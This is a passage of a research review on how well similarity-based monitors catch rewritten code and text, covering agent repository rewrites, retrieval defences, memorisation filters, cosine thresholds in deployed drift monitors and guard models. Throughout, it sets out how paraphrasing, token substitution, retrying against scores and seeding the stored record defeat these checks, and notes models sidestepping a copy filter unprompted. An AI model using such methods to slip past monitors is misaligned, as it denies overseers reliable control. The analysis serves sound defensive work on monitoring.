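*A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which three coding agents had full access to six open-source Python projects and were asked to redesign each from the ground up, three times per agent. None of the instructions mentioned avoiding detection. Of the 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25% similarity on JPlag, and 34 of those also passed a fixed set of tests that compared the rewrite's output with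 the original's.

The researchers chose the 25% cut-off, but a lower one wouldn't solve the problem. Rewrites of different projects scored up to 10.5% against each other, and 22 of the 54 rewrites scored no higher than that against their own source. A monitor with a cut-off just above 10.5% would therefore still miss about 40% of them.

Scores also varied widely between identical runs. On one project, the same agent with the same instructions produced rewrites that scored 48%, 2% and 39%. In 7 of the 18 combinations of agent and project, the three runs had scores on both sides of 25%. Some of the high scores came from original files that the agent had failed to delete. Someone who could check the scores and keep the lowest of the three would have got 17.2% or less for every combination, though in two combinations none of the three rewrites passed the tests.

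It is less certain how much function these rewrites retained than it is for the disguised homework. Each project had only five or six tests, which ran between 20% and 58% of the original's lines, so a rewrite could pass them all and still lack untested features.

In *Launder-Bench*, Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026) made the link to the source harder to find. Their agent wrote tests and a description of what each part of a project does, then rebuilt the project without seeing the original code. They drew projects from a pool of 282, changed the programming language in some cases, and kept only the rewrites that passed the tests.

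They then tested whether detectors could tell rewrites of a project from independent projects in the same field. Of the methods that worked on all the code, the best was an embedding model called UniXcoder, with an AUROC of 0.66. Its AUROC was 0.83 when both versions were in Java. A comparison based on weighted word counts scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

UniXcoder ranked the true source first among 20 candidates for 22% of the rewrites. When Hu and colleagues also required the rewrite to be more similar to its source than any independent project in the same field was, only 1% of the rewrites met both conditions. An operator who set the cut-off high enough to avoid flagging any independent project would therefore miss nearly all the rewrites.

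This is a harder task than some monitors face. A licence auditor needs to know whether a program derives from a particular source, and must not accuse someone who wrote a similar program independently. A monitor meant to block a dangerous program should also block independent versions, so many of the "innocent" projects in this test would be targets for it. Moumoula and colleagues also looked for other traces of the source. Rewrites used many of the same external libraries and distinctive constants as the original, but so did programs that one of the researchers wrote from a description of the task. Shared libraries and constants can therefore help to identify a program's purpose, but they are weak evidence that it was derived from a particular source.

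### What carries over to prose

The disguised homework shows that a rewritten program can keep all of its function and still score below a similarity cut-off that teachers would use. Prose experiments cannot show this as clearly, because a reworded paragraph's low score may reflect lost meaning. However, the disguised copies kept the original code and added to it. For rewrites that replace nearly all the code, the evidence shows only that tested behaviour can survive at very low similarity.

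Normalising undoes a disguise almost completely when someone has written a rule for it, but much less when a language model has made many different changes at once. More rules would help, but they can't cover every case. A perfect normaliser would give two programs the same form exactly when they behave the same, and computer scientists have proved that no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave the same.

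Prose is harder still, since it has no compiler and no exact definition of equivalence. An operator could have a language model restate all the texts in a plain standard form before comparing them, which might remove many differences in wording. But the model could drop a condition or change a number, and the operator would have no test to run on the result.

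## Experiments on monitors that search a record of earlier texts

Plagiarism detectors for code compare each program with others on file. Krishna and colleagues proposed a similar monitor for prose, called retrieval. It lets a company check whether its own language model produced a text, even if someone has since paraphrased it.

### How the retrieval defence works

The method has five steps:

1. The company stores every output of its model.
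2. An encoder computes an embedding for each stored output.
3. When someone submits a text to check, the same encoder embeds that text.
4. A program computes the cosine similarity between the new embedding and every stored one, and keeps the highest value.
5. If that value exceeds a threshold *T*, the program reports that the model wrote the text.

With **y′** for the embedding of the submitted text and **y₁** to **y_N** for the stored embeddings, the score is

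score = max over i of (**y′** · **yᵢ**) / (‖**y′**‖ × ‖**yᵢ**‖)

An unaltered output always scores 1, because it matches its own stored copy, and a paraphrase scores lower.

The score is the highest of *N* comparisons, so an innocent text has more chances of a coincidental match as the record grows. If each comparison had an independent chance *p* of exceeding the threshold *T*, the false positive rate would be 1 − (1 − p)^N. To keep that rate at 1%, *p* would have to be about one in 100 million for a record of a million texts, and about one in 1.5 billion for a record of 15 million texts. The operator therefore has to raise *T* for larger records to hold the rate steady, and some paraphrases will then score below it.

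Krishna and colleagues tried the search with the encoder P-SP and with BM25, a standard formula that ranks stored texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 scores have no fixed scale, so the researchers used BM25 only to find the best match and then scored the pair by word overlap:

overlap = 2 × (shared words) / (words in the first text + words in the second)

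A 100-word rewrite that shares 50 words with its 110-word source would score 100/210, or 0.48.

### Results with 15 million stored texts

In their largest test, Krishna and colleagues used passages that a language model had written in the style of old books or Wikipedia articles. They paraphrased 2,000 of these passages with DIPPER, their paragraph rewriter, and searched for the originals with BM25. The table shows the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

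| Stored texts | Books | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| 15 million | 97.3% | 80.4% |

The larger record hardly affected the results on books but lowered them by almost ten points on Wikipedia text, probably because encyclopedia entries on related subjects resemble each other more than passages from different novels do.

The length of a text affects detection more than the size of the record does. In a test with two million stored texts, the search caught under 25% of paraphrases when it used only their first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). The rate rose quickly with length and began to level off at about 50 tokens. A short text has few distinctive words, and many stored texts may contain the same ones. This kind of monitor would therefore work poorly on brief outputs such as a password, a command or a one-line reply.

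At a 1% false positive rate, a monitor that reads every output would also flag 10,000 of every million innocent ones.

### Why word overlap beat the encoder

BM25 detected paraphrases better than P-SP in every comparison, even though P-SP's designers trained it to recognise them. The next table shows detection rates for GPT2-XL's answers after DIPPER's heaviest rewriting. The innocent texts were people's answers to the same questions.

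| Record searched | P-SP | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 answers by GPT2-XL | 87.7% | 97.8% |
| 9,000 answers by three models to the same questions | 75.4% | 95.2% |
| 3,000 answers by GPT2-XL and 43,000 shared chatbot replies | 84.8% | 97.5% |

Adding 43,000 mostly unrelated replies to the record lowered P-SP's detection rate by about three points, while adding 6,000 answers to the same questions lowered it by twelve. The encoder does worse when the record has many texts about the same thing, because independent answers to one question have similar embeddings. The operator then has to set a high threshold to avoid flagging human answers, and many paraphrases fall below it.

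Word overlap separates the two cases better because a paraphrase usually keeps the names, numbers and unusual words of its source. At the setting used here, DIPPER aims to change about 60% of the words and keep the rest. It also reorders the content, but neither method uses word order.

BM25's success shows that DIPPER left many words unchanged, so the "heaviest rewriting" altered the texts much less than the phrase implies. A rewriter that replaced nearly all of the words could defeat BM25. The full faithful rewrites that Frias collected kept so few of the original words that a word search would find almost no matches.

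### Tests with newer rewriters

PAN, which ran the author-masking contests, revived its plagiarism task in 2025, using language models to produce the plagiarized text. Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) describe the task in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*. They paired scientific papers on similar subjects, had one of three open models paraphrase paragraphs from the first paper, and inserted the paraphrases into the second. Entrants had to find the paraphrased paragraphs and match them to their sources.

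The organisers also ran their own simple monitors. Each one took a paragraph from the second paper, found the most similar paragraph in the first, and flagged the pair if the cosine similarity passed a cut-off chosen on training data. The best encoder, Linq, had a detection rate of 0.83 and a precision of 0.45, so more than half of the pairs it flagged were false positives. An older program that looks for matching runs of words had a detection rate of only 0.05, because paraphrasing breaks up the runs even when many individual words remain.

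Results varied greatly with the choice of encoder. One built on Llama flagged uncopied paragraphs at about twice the rate of copied ones. Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute this to their choice of papers, since papers on the same subject contain similar paragraphs even without copying. The cut-offs also transferred poorly to a plagiarism collection from 2012, where Linq's detection rate fell to 0.42, although part of the drop came from splitting the older texts in an unsuitable way.

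*Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) reports that simple embedding similarity found the 2025 rewrites relatively easily. In the harder 2026 task, language models merged two to four papers into one, and entrants had to find the sources among 100,000 articles (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, 2026). The figures below are for 200 merged papers and give the average share of a paper's sources that appeared among the first ten search results.

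| Method | Sources found |
|---|---|
| Matching numbers only | 17.0% |
| Linq embeddings | 44.5% |
| BM25 | 57.7% |
| Best entry, BM25 and an encoder combined | 85.4% |

Word search beat the encoder again, even with much newer rewriters. The organisers attribute this to the specialised terms in physics and computer science papers, which survive heavy paraphrasing. The winning team searched for each sentence separately and added up the results, and single sentences worked better than any longer stretch of text. Searching by sentence often avoids the mixing of sources in a whole document's embedding, because a single sentence often comes from only one source.

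BM25 may have led partly because the organisers kept only papers with recoverable traces of their sources. In a second set of 543 papers, which they did not filter this way, BM25 found 55.0% of the sources and Linq found 53.3%. Ranking is also easier than monitoring. These systems return the closest articles for any paper, including an honest one, and the contest did not measure how often a threshold would have produced a false alarm.

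### Rewriting the same text five times

Krishna and colleagues paraphrased each text only once. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested repeated paraphrasing, with up to five rounds that each rewrote the previous paraphrase. The paper is better known for proving a limit on detectors that rely on differences between human and machine text, but a search of stored outputs doesn't rely on those differences.

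In one experiment, the record held 1,000 news-style passages of about 300 tokens each, generated by OPT-1.3B, a small open model. The test also included 1,000 passages written by people, which the monitor should not flag. DIPPER then rewrote the machine-written passages repeatedly. The search still detected almost all of them after one round, but its accuracy had fallen below about 60% after five.

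Accuracy came close to 50% only when the researchers kept, for each passage, whichever of the five versions the detector scored lowest. That requires access to the detector's scores, which a company can refuse. Krishna and colleagues point out that outsiders can't build their own copy of the detector because they don't have the record. Rewriting five times without seeing the scores is the more realistic test for a private monitor.

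Sadasivan and colleagues conclude from three kinds of evidence that repeated rewriting degrades the text only slightly. One is perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, which rose by 1.7 points on the passages in the retrieval test. But perplexity measures fluency, so it doesn't show whether the rewritten text is still correct.

For the second, they rewrote 200 encyclopedia passages and checked whether a language model could still answer a question about each one. The model scored 97% on the originals and 95.5% after five rounds of rewriting with DIPPER. However, they gave the model the correct answer in its instructions and asked only whether its own answer matched, so it could say yes without finding anything in the passage. One question per passage would also miss most omissions.

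Human ratings are the best of the three. Three people compared each rewrite with its original on the five-point scale that Krishna and colleagues used. A rating of 4 allows minor factual changes, 3 means the rewrite differs significantly, and 2 means it shares the topic but has lost most of the information.

| Rounds | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 3 | Rated 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | 29.8% | 0% |
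| 2 | 77.2% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 33.3% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 61.4% | 21.1% | 17.5% |

The ratings are noisy because each row covers only 20 passages, but the share of passages that had lost most of their information rose from zero to more than a sixth. In one published example, surgeons remove a patient's appendix in the original passage but "a large primary cancer and five smaller growths" in the rewrite.

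### Did the monitor fail, or did the text lose its meaning?

The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) gives two possible explanations for the result. The rewritten text may have kept its meaning but used words that the search couldn't match, in which case the monitor failed. Or five rounds of rewriting may have changed the meaning so much that the text no longer matched the original, in which case the monitor was arguably right to pass it. Krishna and colleagues favour the second explanation, since they expect repeated paraphrasing to cause "excessive semantic drift".

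The published figures don't show how many rewrites both escaped detection and kept most of their content. If 40% of the fifth-round rewrites escaped and 61% kept most of their content, anywhere from 1% to 40% could have done both. Even that range assumes that the ratings apply to the passages in the retrieval test, but the raters saw passages from a different, larger model.

There is weak evidence that flaws in the monitor partly explain why it missed rewrites. After one round, raters gave 30% of rewrites a 3, yet the search caught nearly all of them, so that much damage doesn't by itself hide a text. After five rounds, the proportion of rewrites that the search missed was about twice the proportion rated 2, so some of the missed texts had probably kept much of their content.

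PAN's 2026 results offer a clearer case of the same kind. For many papers merged from three sources, most systems found the source that the model had added last but missed the first two, which had been through an extra round of rewriting. The winning system found those two, so they were still traceable. One paper, however, had lost its sources. Every system scored zero on it, and when Greiner-Petter and colleagues read it, they found a text about digital health tools with no obvious connection to its sources, which were about video production and image recognition. They could not say how many papers in the unselected set had also lost their sources, which is one reason they did not use that set for the main contest.

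An experiment to decide the question would measure detection and meaning on the same texts:

1. Store a few thousand outputs whose content people can check, such as technical instructions or factual reports. Before any rewriting, list the facts that each one must convey.
2. Rewrite each output several times in succession, and run every version through the monitor at a fixed false positive rate.
3. Draw random samples from the versions that escaped and from those that the monitor caught in the same round.
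4. Have people who know the subject check both samples against the lists of facts, and note anything false that the rewrite added. They should not know which versions escaped.
5. Report the share of all rewrites that both escaped and kept every essential fact.

If the monitor failed, the escaped texts should be about as faithful to their sources as the ones it caught, but if they escaped because they lost meaning, they should be less faithful. With a sample of 300 texts, the margin of error for the share of faithful ones would be at most about six percentage points. Running a second search method on the escaped texts would also help, since any source it finds that the first method missed must have left some trace in the rewritten text.

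Later studies cover parts of this problem. *PADBen* (2025) measures how far the embeddings of texts move over up to ten rounds of paraphrasing. A cosine monitor would measure this movement too, but it could come from new wording or from new meaning. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that small changes in phrasing and fact accumulate when models repeatedly process their own outputs. Most of its experiments use chains of translation, so changes may accumulate at a different rate when paraphrasing within one language.

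Repeated paraphrasing may also stop causing drift. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which it settled on a fixed wording or a short cycle of wordings. After that point, further rounds would neither help the rewriter nor do more damage. None of these three studies compares the meaning of texts that escaped a record search with that of texts that didn't.

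### Filters that block copied training text

Language models can memorise parts of their training data, including private information and copyrighted work, and some companies already use one kind of match monitor to filter outputs that repeat it. GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code.

In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a stricter filter of this type, MemFree, to see what would still get through. As the model writes, MemFree checks whether the next token would complete a run of ten tokens on record and, if so, makes the model choose a different one. The record is a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored item but occasionally matches one that isn't there. For a training set of about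 800 gigabytes, it took up 1.6 gigabytes, because the researchers stored only runs that the training data repeats often.

MemFree blocks every exact copy of a stored ten-token run, but a model can evade it by changing every tenth token. In a 50-token passage, that takes five changes and leaves 90% of the tokens the same. Ippolito and colleagues found that models made such changes without being told to evade the filter. When the filter blocked the most likely token, the models used a misspelling, different spacing or a synonym, and then returned to the memorised text.

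Copilot's filter had the same weakness. It blocked a famous routine for computing inverse square roots. But when the prompt used French variable names, Copilot produced the same routine with French names, and the filter did not block it. The model carried the style of the prompt into the memorised code, so nobody had to rewrite the output afterwards.

The researchers counted a continuation as a near copy if its BLEU score, which measures shared words and phrases, was above 0.75. By that definition, unfiltered models produced up to twice as many memorised passages as a count of exact copies had found. The researchers chose the cut-off by looking at examples, and they warn that it may misclassify some passages and that a filter using it could block many harmless texts.

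MemFree differs from the retrieval defence in what happens after a match. A monitor that blocks a text or sends it to a person doesn't help the model evade it. MemFree makes the model retry until its output passes, so the system itself searches for wording that the filter can't match. An operator who automatically regenerates every blocked output takes a similar risk, whatever kind of similarity the monitor measures.

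### What semantic matching has added

Later work on copied text has moved towards looser matching, partly because the law does not require exact copying. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that the test for copyright infringement in the United States is substantial similarity. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) measures copying by long blocks of nearly identical text, since requiring an exact match over tens of thousands of tokens would miss obvious copies. This is a cautious standard for proving that a model has memorised a book. It leaves out short passages and would miss a thorough paraphrase.

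Some safeguards still target only exact wording. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) introduces BloomScrub, which finds long quotations with a Bloom filter and has a model rewrite them, repeating the process until none remain. It can guarantee that no long quotation survives, which may be enough for a copyright owner worried about quotation. But it would be useless to an operator trying to keep dangerous content from getting out, because a paraphrase can still convey that content.

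A drop in exact copies can hide a rise in looser ones. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) tests a way of steering a model away from memorised text. On one model, mild steering reduced exact copying. However, the share of outputs that did not match the original exactly but had a cosine similarity to it above 0.8 rose from 0.307 to 0.356. The paper cautions that high cosine similarity doesn't prove a leak, because two texts may be similar for legitimate reasons.

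Semantic matching is most developed in a related task, where AI developers search their training data for test questions. They do this because a model that has seen the questions will get an inflated score. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a layered search, first for exact matches, then for shared runs of eight words or tokens, and finally for pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.95.

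In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's developers used simple similarity measures to shortlist pairs of training texts and test questions, then had a language model judge whether each training text derived from the question it was paired with. They tested this method on copies that they had altered by paraphrasing, translation and other means. The model identified 87.5% of the altered copies in one test and 79.1% in another, and wrongly flagged only one text.

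This division of labour deals with the main weakness of a fixed cosine threshold. The similarity search can use a low threshold because a false match only adds one more reading by the judge. Few texts reach the judge, so it can be a strong, expensive model. The second step is necessary because related texts are much more common than true copies. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that texts with the same meaning as a test question were rare in a large training collection, even though most test questions had at least one.

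These results don't measure how well the method would resist an adversary, because most of the people whose writing ends up in training data had no reason to hide a test question from a similarity search. A deliberate rewriter would try to keep the text off the shortlist, and the judge couldn't correct that omission because it reads only shortlisted texts.

### What the operator has to have on record

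A search can only find what the record contains. Krishna and colleagues wanted to detect whether a particular model had written a text, and the company could store every output for that purpose. An overseer usually wants to know whether an output is harmful, and no record contains every harmful text. If a model devises a new way to damage a system, its description may not resemble anything in the record. The search would then return a low score, and the monitor would pass the output even if the model had not rewritten it.

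Record searches are therefore better suited to protecting known material. An operator could store confidential documents, model outputs that a reviewer has already rejected, or published instructions for a dangerous procedure, and check whether new outputs restate them. The operator should split the record into short passages, as the PAN results suggest, so that averaging over a long report doesn't hide one copied paragraph. The monitor should also join related outputs before searching, because a model could spread a document over several short messages. Krishna and colleagues recommend something similar for text that a user generates in small pieces.

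The record also needs protection, because Sadasivan and colleagues showed that anyone who can add to it can cause false alarms. If a teacher asks the model to paraphrase a student's essay, the company stores the paraphrase, and the student's essay then appears to be machine-written. This worked every time in their test. A record that automatically stores an untrusted model's outputs lets that model influence what the monitor will flag later. Memorised text causes false alarms without bad intent, because once the model has recited a famous speech, every later copy will match the record. Krishna and colleagues suggest also searching the training data to recognise such cases.

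Lowering the threshold can't make up for gaps in the record. A lower threshold might catch a new harmful output on the same subject as a stored one, but it would also flag harmless work on that subject. A laboratory that stored one dangerous protocol and set the threshold low enough to catch unknown variants could end up reviewing much of its ordinary biology work.

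## Audits of fixed similarity thresholds in working software

Many programs built on language models compare two texts by cosine similarity and act when the score crosses a fixed threshold. Frias, whose audit supplied the study drug example, collected such programs and tested whether the scores could support the decisions based on them.

### Thresholds in use

A keyword search found 36 places in published code that might contain such a check. Frias opened 11 of them and found nine real checks, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. The table shows some of the decisions that these and other programs make. LlamaIndex and LangChain are toolkits for building applications on language models.

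| Decision | Software | Cosine threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Is this rewrite still the same instruction? | The deployed drift monitor | 0.60 |
| Is this answer correct, judged against a reference answer? | LlamaIndex | 0.80 |
| Can a stored answer serve for this new question? | Semantic caches | 0.80 |
| Is this document redundant? | LangChain | 0.95 |
| Should the program merge these two entries? | One of the nine surveyed checks | 0.95 |

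The search shows that such thresholds exist in working software, but not how common they are, because Frias did not draw a random sample.

### Separating wording from meaning

An instruction to withhold the study drug scored 0.9608 for similarity to a version that changed "withhold" to "administer". A score that depends more on wording than on meaning will rate this reversal above a faithful restatement that changes nearly every word.

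To measure the two influences separately, Frias built a set of 80 text pairs. Half tested whether two hypotheses were the same, and half tested whether a constraint had survived a rewrite. Each half had ten original texts, and each original had four variants, which either kept or reversed its meaning in either close or distant wording. An invented set for "Do not open the valve before the pressure drops" might look like this:

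| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Do not open the valve until the pressure drops | Keep it shut until the gauge has fallen |
| Opposite decision | Open the valve before the pressure drops | Release it while the gauge still reads high |

People who write test examples without this design tend to produce only the bottom-left and top-right cells, because they are the easiest ways to reverse or restate a sentence. Frias compared just those two cells using nine encoder setups on both tasks. In 13 of the 18 combinations, every reversal scored higher than every faithful restatement (an AUROC of 0), so the encoders seemed to rank the sentences exactly backwards by meaning.

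Comparing texts within a column, where the wording is about equally close, gave AUROCs between 0.440 and 0.815. The deployed monitor's encoder scored 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other, about the same as guessing. The two best encoders, bge and mxbai, reached 0.79 to 0.90 when both the reversal and the paraphrase shared about 72% of their vocabulary with the original. Some encoders therefore detect a reversal, but the estimates are rough because each cell has only ten pairs. The 95% interval around the best result runs from 0.73 to 1.00.

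The lopsided comparison gives a misleading picture of what encoders can represent, but a drift monitor does have to handle such cases. Someone who wants to reverse an instruction unnoticed will keep its wording, and an honest assistant asked to rephrase it will change the wording.

Even a good encoder needs different thresholds for closely worded and distantly worded pairs. The best thresholds for the two typically differed by 0.26, and a fixed threshold has to serve both. Frias tested five thresholds from real software with every encoder and task, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of innocent texts that pass. A monitor that approves everything scores 0.5. The median score was 0.525 and the highest was 0.700.

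### A deployed monitor that approved everything

The working drift monitor flagged none of 56 rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning. It flagged only similarity scores below 0.60, and these rewrites all scored between 0.832 and 0.9997. It also passed all 15 faithful rewrites, which scored between 0.869 and 0.993.

This result alone shows only that the threshold was much too low, but raising it would have helped very little. Even the best threshold Frias could find using the test answers gave a balanced accuracy of only 0.58.

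The next table shows, for each type of change, the chance that a faithful rewrite scored higher than a changed one. It covers two collections of texts, the second written in a separate session.

| Change | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" becomes "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Different quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

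Weakened obligations and altered quantities were harder for this monitor to detect than negation, the best-known weakness of encoders. Each row covers only a handful of texts, so the order is more informative than the exact values.

The toolkits made similar errors at their default settings. Depending on the encoder, the LlamaIndex check accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers. When two documents disagreed, LangChain's filter discarded one as redundant in 20% to 90% of cases. Frias also read the test suites for four such components and found no test with two texts that shared their wording but required different decisions.

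This is a small audit of one deployed system by a single author affiliated with the company Eigenforma. One language model wrote the texts, mostly short software and clinical instructions, and one annotator labelled them. Nobody chose the changes to evade the monitor. The detection rate was already zero, so an adversary could not have lowered it, but might have found changes that the better encoders would also miss.

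### Repairs that worked only on familiar text

Frias tested three repairs on the drift monitor's two collections. The first replaced the encoder with mxbai, the second combined the cosine with a count of shared words, and the third used an entailment model instead. Guessing would score 0.5 in every row, though the last row reports AUROC.

| Repair | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
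| Better encoder | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Cosine and word overlap together | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Entailment model | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Frias had predicted that the second repair would succeed, but it failed because the relation between wording and meaning differed between the collections. Faithful rewrites shared 11% to 50% of their vocabulary with the originals in the first collection and 6% to 79% in the second, so a correction fitted to one collection didn't work on the other. A developer who tested only on the first collection would have released a monitor that did no better than guessing on other people's writing.

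*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026), a much larger study of semantic caches, had a similar problem. It added a small model that read each new question together with the stored answer and judged borderline matches. Without special training, the model helped on one set of chatbot questions but did worse than a plain threshold on web searches. After training on labelled matches from the same source, it beat the threshold in all 18 comparisons across three datasets.

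But on three and a half years of customer messages to the telecoms company Comcast, the same training lowered the model's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.68. The share of borderline matches that were reusable had risen from 1.0% in the training period to 5.2% in the test period. A trained second check can work well, but the operator has to keep testing it on recent text.

### Negation, roles and quantities in other tests

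Two studies from 2025 support the claim that encoders often miss small changes in meaning, but they make the problem look less extreme than Frias's lopsided comparison does. In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested 29 encoders on about 13,000 sets of three sentences: an original, a true paraphrase and an altered version. Their program turned a sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, changed one part, and generated a new sentence from the altered graph. Two people checked 200 of the altered sentences and agreed that almost all had changed in meaning.

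An encoder failed if it scored the altered sentence at least as close to the original as the true paraphrase.

| Change | Failures |
|---|---|
| Word replaced by its opposite | 31.0% |
| Negation added or removed | 29.2% |
| Roles swapped ("the tiger bites the snake") | 20.8% |
| Detail removed | 10.3% |
| Specific term replaced by a general one | 8.7% |

The encoders did much better when the true paraphrases kept the original's wording. In one source of paraphrases, the average word similarity to the original was 0.9, and most encoders scored above 0.9 out of 1. In the other, the average similarity was 0.4, and scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.80. This agrees with Frias's point that the wording of a test set can decide the result.

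The model behind Frias's deployed monitor ranked 11th of the 29 models in the study. It scored 0.89 on the closely worded paraphrases and 0.65 on the others, which is well above guessing. Frias's near-chance result may be partly due to the small sample, or to the reversals and paraphrases keeping equal amounts of the original wording. Li and colleagues kept only altered sentences that an entailment model confidently labelled as contradictions, so their test leaves out subtler changes such as "must" to "should".

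Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, used a program to negate sentences from a standard collection of pairs rated for similarity. One of these sentences was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People had rated a rewording of it 0.96 out of 1 for similarity, but eight of nine encoders scored the negated sentence as closer to the original than the rewording, and the ninth scored the two equally.

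That example is worse than average. Among pairs that people rated between 0.8 and 1, the encoders scored the true match higher than the negation in 77% of cases. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, meaning roughly equivalent with some important difference, the figure was 48%. Nearly all the negated sentences scored at least 0.6 against their originals on every encoder, so a drift monitor with Frias's threshold would have passed almost all of them.

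Cao's repair assumes that the embedding contains information about negation but that the cosine gives it too little weight. Each entry in the list contributes one product to the cosine, so Cao measured how much more each entry contributed for paraphrases than for negations, on average, and called this v. The repair then multiplies the entries by weights proportional to

exp(a × v)

where a larger *a* gives more influence to the entries that respond to negation. This improved the results on two kinds of negation test without retraining the encoder. Cao applies the weights only where negation matters, because they could make the embedding worse for tasks such as finding texts on the same subject.

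Evidence from encoders that compare text with images supports the assumption. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" to a text moved its embedding in a fairly consistent direction, by about 31% of the embedding's length, but that the similarity comparison reflected this shift poorly.

Errors with numbers may be harder to fix. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 encoders questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The encoders scored the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Encoders built on large language models averaged 56%, and the average over all encoders fell to 50% on four-digit whole numbers.

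This test requires an encoder to identify which number satisfies a condition, while a drift monitor only has to detect that a number has changed. The low scores are therefore indirect evidence about drift monitors, though they fit Frias's result on quantities. A simple program that compares the numbers in the two texts would catch many such changes without an encoder.

### Guard models that change their verdict

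A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It doesn't compare the text with a reference, so it avoids the weakness of cosine similarity, but its label can still depend on wording. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open guard models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41, so the usual threshold of 0.5 would label the second refusal unsafe.

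The researchers had a small Qwen model write several paraphrases of each response and counted how often at least one paraphrase received the opposite verdict. This happened for less than 1% of the responses that a guard model had confidently called safe, and for between 36% and 75% of those it had confidently called unsafe, depending on the model. The second figure is more relevant to evasion, because a person trying several wordings needs only one to pass. It probably rests on few responses, since several of the percentages are round numbers such as 50% and 75%.

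Some of the changed verdicts may also have been correct, because the same small Qwen model checked whether each paraphrase kept the meaning, and it did so unreliably. In a test on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs the model accepted had a human rating of at least 0.8.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give all paraphrases of a response nearly the same score. Using the average score as the target made the models more consistent, but partly because they called more texts safe, and their accuracy fell. A better method set a lower target when a few paraphrases looked much safer than the rest. With this method, the share of responses whose verdict changed under paraphrasing, averaged over confident and borderline responses, fell from 28–51% to 7–25%, and accuracy on a separate safety test rose slightly for five of the six models.

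In one published example, the training helped the guard model recognise softened language. Before training, the model gave a score of 0.26 to a statement that people with intellectual disabilities should be kept away from society, and 0.87 to a more polite version that recommended separation for everyone's benefit. After training, the scores were 0.09 and 0.25, so the model labelled both unsafe.

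The improvement carried over only partly to styles absent from the training data, such as legal language and pirate talk. Verdicts changed less often for responses confidently rated unsafe in all six models, but more often for those confidently rated safe in three. The study did not test texts rewritten specifically to defeat the trained models.

### The cost of widening a threshold

An operator worried about evasion can lower a match monitor's cosine threshold or raise a drift monitor's, but either change means flagging more innocent texts.

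Some errors remain at every setting because, as *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) points out, no threshold can pass a faithful text and stop a changed one that scores higher. The reversed study drug instruction scored 0.9608, and the lowest-scoring faithful rewrite in Frias's collections scored 0.869. A drift monitor that passes that rewrite must also pass the reversed instruction.

Semantic caches show that a stricter threshold can have serious drawbacks on ordinary text. Like a drift monitor, a cache treats two texts as equivalent if their similarity score is high enough. It makes an error when, for example, someone asks how to pause a subscription and gets the stored answer about cancelling one. Xin and Abouelseoud measured this on 60,000 chatbot questions and 150,000 web searches. All figures are percentages of all requests.

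| Threshold | Chatbot: answers reused | Chatbot: wrong | Searches: answers reused | Searches: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7 | 11.4 | 85.6 | 34.3 |
| 0.97 | 72.8 | 5.2 | 28.1 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 36.1 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 1.4 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.99 removed most of the errors, but it also removed 62% of the correct reuses for chatbot questions and 81% for searches. A cache can generate a new answer in those cases, but a drift monitor with the same scores would send all those faithful texts to a reviewer. The true error rates are lower than those in the table, because a blinded human check found that many high-similarity matches labelled wrong were acceptable. The first author has a commercial product in this area.

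The results at 0.80 also show that a threshold can work well for one kind of text and poorly for another. *GPT Semantic Cache* (2024) describes a cache whose developers tried thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9 and chose 0.8, where more than 97% of reused answers were right. The table implies that at the same threshold, about 89% of reused answers were right for chatbot questions and 60% for searches.

Setting a separate threshold for each stored text avoids having to find one that suits them all, but it needs a lot of data. Xin and Abouelseoud tested the method from *vCache*, which learns each threshold from earlier matches. The method kept wrong answers below 1% of requests but reused an answer for fewer than 4% of requests, because most stored texts never collected enough matches.

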